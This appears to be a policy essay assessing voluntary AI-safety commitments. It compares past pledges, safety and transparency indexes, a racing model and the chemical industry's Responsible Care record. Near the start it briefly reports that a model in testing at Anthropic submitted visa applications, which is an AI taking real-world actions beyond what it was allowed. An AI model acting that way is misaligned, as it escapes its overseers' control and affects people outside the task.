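On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, lead it. Ferguson therefore helps oversee a cooperative agreement with companies that his agency is investigating. His role could give the agreement some of the force it lacks, or make the FTC less willing to embarrass companies the White House is working with.

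The task force first acted after an incident at Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said a model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

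The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, task force officials met the companies and agreed on the first dates, which The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
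| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of December, if it announces the appointment. The minimum standards due a month later will be harder for them to judge because they are internal to each company.

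## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The companies that signed the 2026 accord already had a mixed record on the promises of 2023 and 2024. The table compares eight sets of those promises. It rates how precisely each promise was worded and how much companies had to give up to keep it, and these ratings are judgements.

| Promise | Deadline | Who could check | What happened | Did the promise cause it? | Precision | Cost of keeping it |
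|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments on testing, security and trust | None | Outsiders, from company documents | Companies met 53% of indicators on average | Unknown | Mostly low | Mostly low |
| Munich accord on election deepfakes | The 2024 elections | Outsiders for labels, companies for the rest | Patchy reporting; platforms missed most labels in 2025 | Unknown | Low | Low |
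| Child-safety and image-abuse promises | None | Mostly the companies | Partly kept, with some admitted gaps | Possibly, for Amazon's scanning | Medium | Moderate |
| Government testing | None | The British and American institutes | Little access at first, regular access by 2026 | Partly, along with public funding | Low at Bletchley, higher in the American agreements | Moderate |
| Seoul safety frameworks | February 2025 | Anyone | 12 of 20 signatories had one by December 2025 | Probably, for some later adopters | High on publishing, low on content | Low to publish, high to obey a halt |
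| Anthropic's pause promise | When a model reached a threshold | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 and dropped the promise in 2026 | Probably, for the safeguards | High at first | Very high if a pause came |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | July 2027 | OpenAI | The team got far less than a fifth, according to insiders | Little sign of it | An exact number, but no method | High |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | When a model reached a threshold | OpenAI, and outsiders at release | OpenAI applied it to Astra, on its own reading of the text | Probably, for the limits on Astra | High at first, lower since 2025 | Moderate so far |

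Companies might keep a promise because it is precise, because an outsider can check it, because keeping it takes little money or effort, or because their competitors are doing the same. Each explanation fits some of the cases but is badly wrong about at least one.

### Precision and outside checks

Precise promises ought to constrain a company more than vague ones, which are hard to break. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that the goal was met. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025 came close to that standard, and critics could name the companies that missed the date.

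OpenAI's computing pledge fits this explanation worst, because it gave an exact figure but outsiders could not check whether the company met it. Precise promises may also be less likely to last. Anthropic's pause rule and OpenAI's original ceiling on the risk of released models were both clear enough that a violation would have been recognizable, and each company replaced its rule with looser wording before a model tested it.

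The history of government testing suggests that an outside checker helps, since companies gave more access once a capable institute asked for it. The Seoul frameworks fit this pattern worst. Anyone could see whether a company had published one, yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept the promise.

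Those eight companies faced little more than embarrassment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of approaches to governing AI, rates the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample. Under them, companies define safety, assess themselves and interpret the results, and no institution can make them change, delay or withdraw a model. That was fair in April 2026, but the European Commission gained some of these powers in August.

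### Cost and competition

Companies seem to keep promises more readily when doing so takes few resources. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, while OpenAI's safety researchers reportedly struggled to get the expensive computing power the company had promised. The clearest exception is government testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic came to accept despite the resources it requires.

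Companies also failed to keep some promises that demanded little of them. Half of the White House signatories showed no sign of rewarding people who report flaws in their AI systems. How much a promise demands may affect how far a company goes more than whether it acts at all. For example, OpenAI let outsiders test Astra but gave one evaluator only four business days.

Competition better explains why companies retreated from their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rewrote their frameworks to account for what rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why a company acting alone might see little point in restraint.

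Each company in the model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's stake. With three companies, each takes into account only a third of the extra danger it creates. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

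Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. At racing speed, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period) by 0.083. Without a prize for arriving early, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075, and the contest for the prize accounts for the difference.

If one company slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, so a pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every company. Promises about safeguards don't remove the pressure to race either. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6% while the race continued.

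These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the model would produce the assumed race. The model shows how competition could make a voluntary pledge fail, but it cannot show how strong that effect is in practice.

Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation worst. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it unilaterally delayed its next model by six weeks, though that may have been short enough for the company to accept.

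### The AI Safety Index

The most recent comparison across companies is the *AI Safety Index* that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The table adds whether each company had signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

| Company | Grade | Score | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
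| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | Yes |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. They thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. These are also the four highest-ranked companies. A company that never made a firm pause pledge has none to weaken, so weakening one doesn't mark a company as one of the least careful developers.

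The grades are less exact than their decimals make them look. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or sharply disagreed about Meta. Small differences can also change a letter grade. On the usual American scale, OpenAI's score is 0.02 below a C+, the grade it received in the previous edition.

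The reviewers used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's handling of Astra or Anthropic's delay. They also had more information about the five companies that completed the institute's survey than about Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not respond. All three failing grades went to companies that did not respond.

Mistral objected to the approach itself, telling Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Its customers decide how to adapt and use its models, and can add the safety controls their work requires. This is a reasonable objection to judging an open model by safeguards that its developer can't control after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in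 Seoul, which concerns the developer's own decisions.

The publisher also has a position in the debate. The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. When the previous edition appeared, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants and kept lobbying against binding standards. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped bring about California's SB 53. Reviewers with other views might have given higher grades, though it is less clear that they would have ranked the companies differently.

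### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A narrower measure, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed their method each time, so the averages alone don't show that companies disclosed more after the first pledges and then less.

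| Edition | Average | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | The researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | Reports from the companies, some with new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | A new set of 100 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for six |

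*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* followed the previous index by only six months. Much of the rise in the average score that year came from asking companies directly. In their reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers asked new questions, particularly about training data and how people use the models, and included Chinese companies for the first time. Both changes may have lowered the average score.

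Changes at individual companies are more revealing. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but it did not do so in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Harder questions would lower every company's score but not necessarily reverse the order.

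The index measures much more than the companies promised. The White House signatories agreed to report on their models' abilities and risks, but made no promise to reveal their training data. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, even though it had published no framework for severe risks. The index isn't fully independent of the study of the White House commitments, because Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both.

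### Why signatories look better

In the *AI Safety Index*, the four companies that signed the White House pledges have an average grade of 2.07, and the other five average 0.64. This difference doesn't mean that signing made companies safer.

Any comparison in which companies choose their own group is affected by what researchers call selection. Suppose ten developers differ in how careful they are, and the five most careful sign a pledge because they already do most of what it requires. Even if the pledge has no effect on any of them, the signatories will score higher than the others, by as much as they would have without it.

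The two groups also differ in other ways. All four signatories are American, while only one of the other five is, and a Chinese company such as DeepSeek was unlikely to make promises to the White House. All four signatories also answered the survey, but of the other five, only Z.ai did. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

The Seoul commitments allow a slightly better comparison, because Chinese and European companies also signed them. The pattern is much weaker there. Mistral signed but came last, below DeepSeek, which did not sign. Alibaba signed neither set of commitments but finished ahead of two Seoul signatories.

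Transparency scores also provide little evidence that the pledges made a difference. Wan and colleagues place DeepSeek in the same middle group as OpenAI and Meta. AI21 Labs and Writer, two of the three most open companies, never signed the White House commitments. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. But these companies chose to sign, so the code may not explain the difference.

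Neither index has scores from before the first White House commitments, so the indexes can't show whether signatories improved more than other companies. Economists studying the chemical industry had better data for this kind of comparison.

### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short during the programme's first decade.

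King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme reduced pollution. US law required plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers had figures for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect.

1. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
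2. They estimated what a plant of that size in that branch of the industry would normally emit, and subtracted this from its actual emissions.
3. They combined the results for each company and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences such as size and public visibility.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so their study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. They also warned that members might have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

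Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study, and someone who looked only at that total could easily have wrongly credited the programme with the drop. The same mistake is possible with the AI commitments, because companies have improved their testing and security at a time when customers, legislators and their own incidents also gave them reasons to.

Selection worked differently here, because the dirtier companies were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggested that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen", making companies look alike and protecting the worst from scrutiny. Selection can therefore make a pledge look either better or worse than it is. Anthropic had a detailed framework before it signed in Seoul, as one would expect of a careful company. xAI and Mistral are closer to the members King and Lenox described, although one can't tell from their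 low scores why they signed.

#### Later studies

Two later studies corrected for selection. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. Its main estimate was 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%, while another method gave a reduction of only 0.66.

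One possible reason for the difference is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people living nearby. If so, voluntary promises may work better when breaking them would also hurt the company.

In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. This should have helped if the main problem was the lack of an independent check, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

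Andrew King was more optimistic about the reforms that followed his study. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the association had added outside checks and a system for disciplining members, and that the changes seemed to have helped. He cited evidence that members were more likely to have systems for managing their environmental impact. Vidovic and her colleagues measured emissions, which is stronger evidence about pollution. Their result is a warning for the 2026 accord, whose main new safeguard is an outside auditor.

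#### How far the comparison goes

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with a self-regulation programme in the American nuclear industry, which the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The nuclear programme covered fewer companies, which competed less, and the government's nuclear regulator could punish those that broke the rules. In one case, the industry body shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

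Frontier AI also has only a few leading companies, but they compete intensely, and no American regulator has an equivalent power over their models.

AI also has nothing like the yearly emissions reports. Abuse imagery and missing labels can be counted, though with difficulty, but there is no annual figure for a catastrophe that has not happened. The Responsible Care case therefore can't prove that the AI pledges failed, but it is a reason not to assume they worked just because the companies that signed them became more careful.

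### The case for the commitments

King argues that self-regulation can be useful where governments cannot act, especially when companies operate across borders. Wang and colleagues say it also lets companies try different ways of keeping a promise and concentrate on the problem instead of on limiting their legal risk.

The AI commitments also gave companies, governments and critics a common vocabulary, and served as a template for law in Europe and California. Critics could also cite them as a standard. British lawmakers could accuse Google of breaking commitments it had signed in Seoul over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without those commitments, they could have complained only that Google was slow to publish a report.

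Public comparisons may put some pressure on companies. Tegmark told Axios that his institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered it after showing little interest at first. He has an obvious reason to believe the survey has influence, but the rise in participation is easy to confirm.

The main reply is that legislators copied the commitments' weaknesses along with their vocabulary, since California still lets companies choose their own thresholds. Legislators also don't always need a pledge to work from, as the Take It Down Act shows. The commitments probably helped lawmakers most on severe risks, where they could build on company frameworks.

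### The case against them

Tegmark complains that companies make safety promises while lobbying against laws that would bind them. A government that can point to a promise may feel less need to legislate. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California, for example, would have let voluntary agreements substitute for state rules.

A company can also gain a reputation for responsibility without earning it. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points to a related problem, free riding. Failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others.

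There is little evidence that the pledges delayed regulation. Biden issued his executive order three months after the first White House commitments, and the EU, California and New York passed laws while companies' promises were in force. Some of these laws might have come sooner or been stricter without the pledges, but lobbying and fear of falling behind competitors are at least as likely to have weakened them.

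The argument about reputation is stronger, because several companies took credit for signing the Seoul commitments and then published nothing. Signing still carries some risk for a company that attracts attention. Google and OpenAI have had to answer detailed accusations of breaking their commitments. xAI avoided that accusation over Grok's abuse images because it had never signed a relevant commitment.
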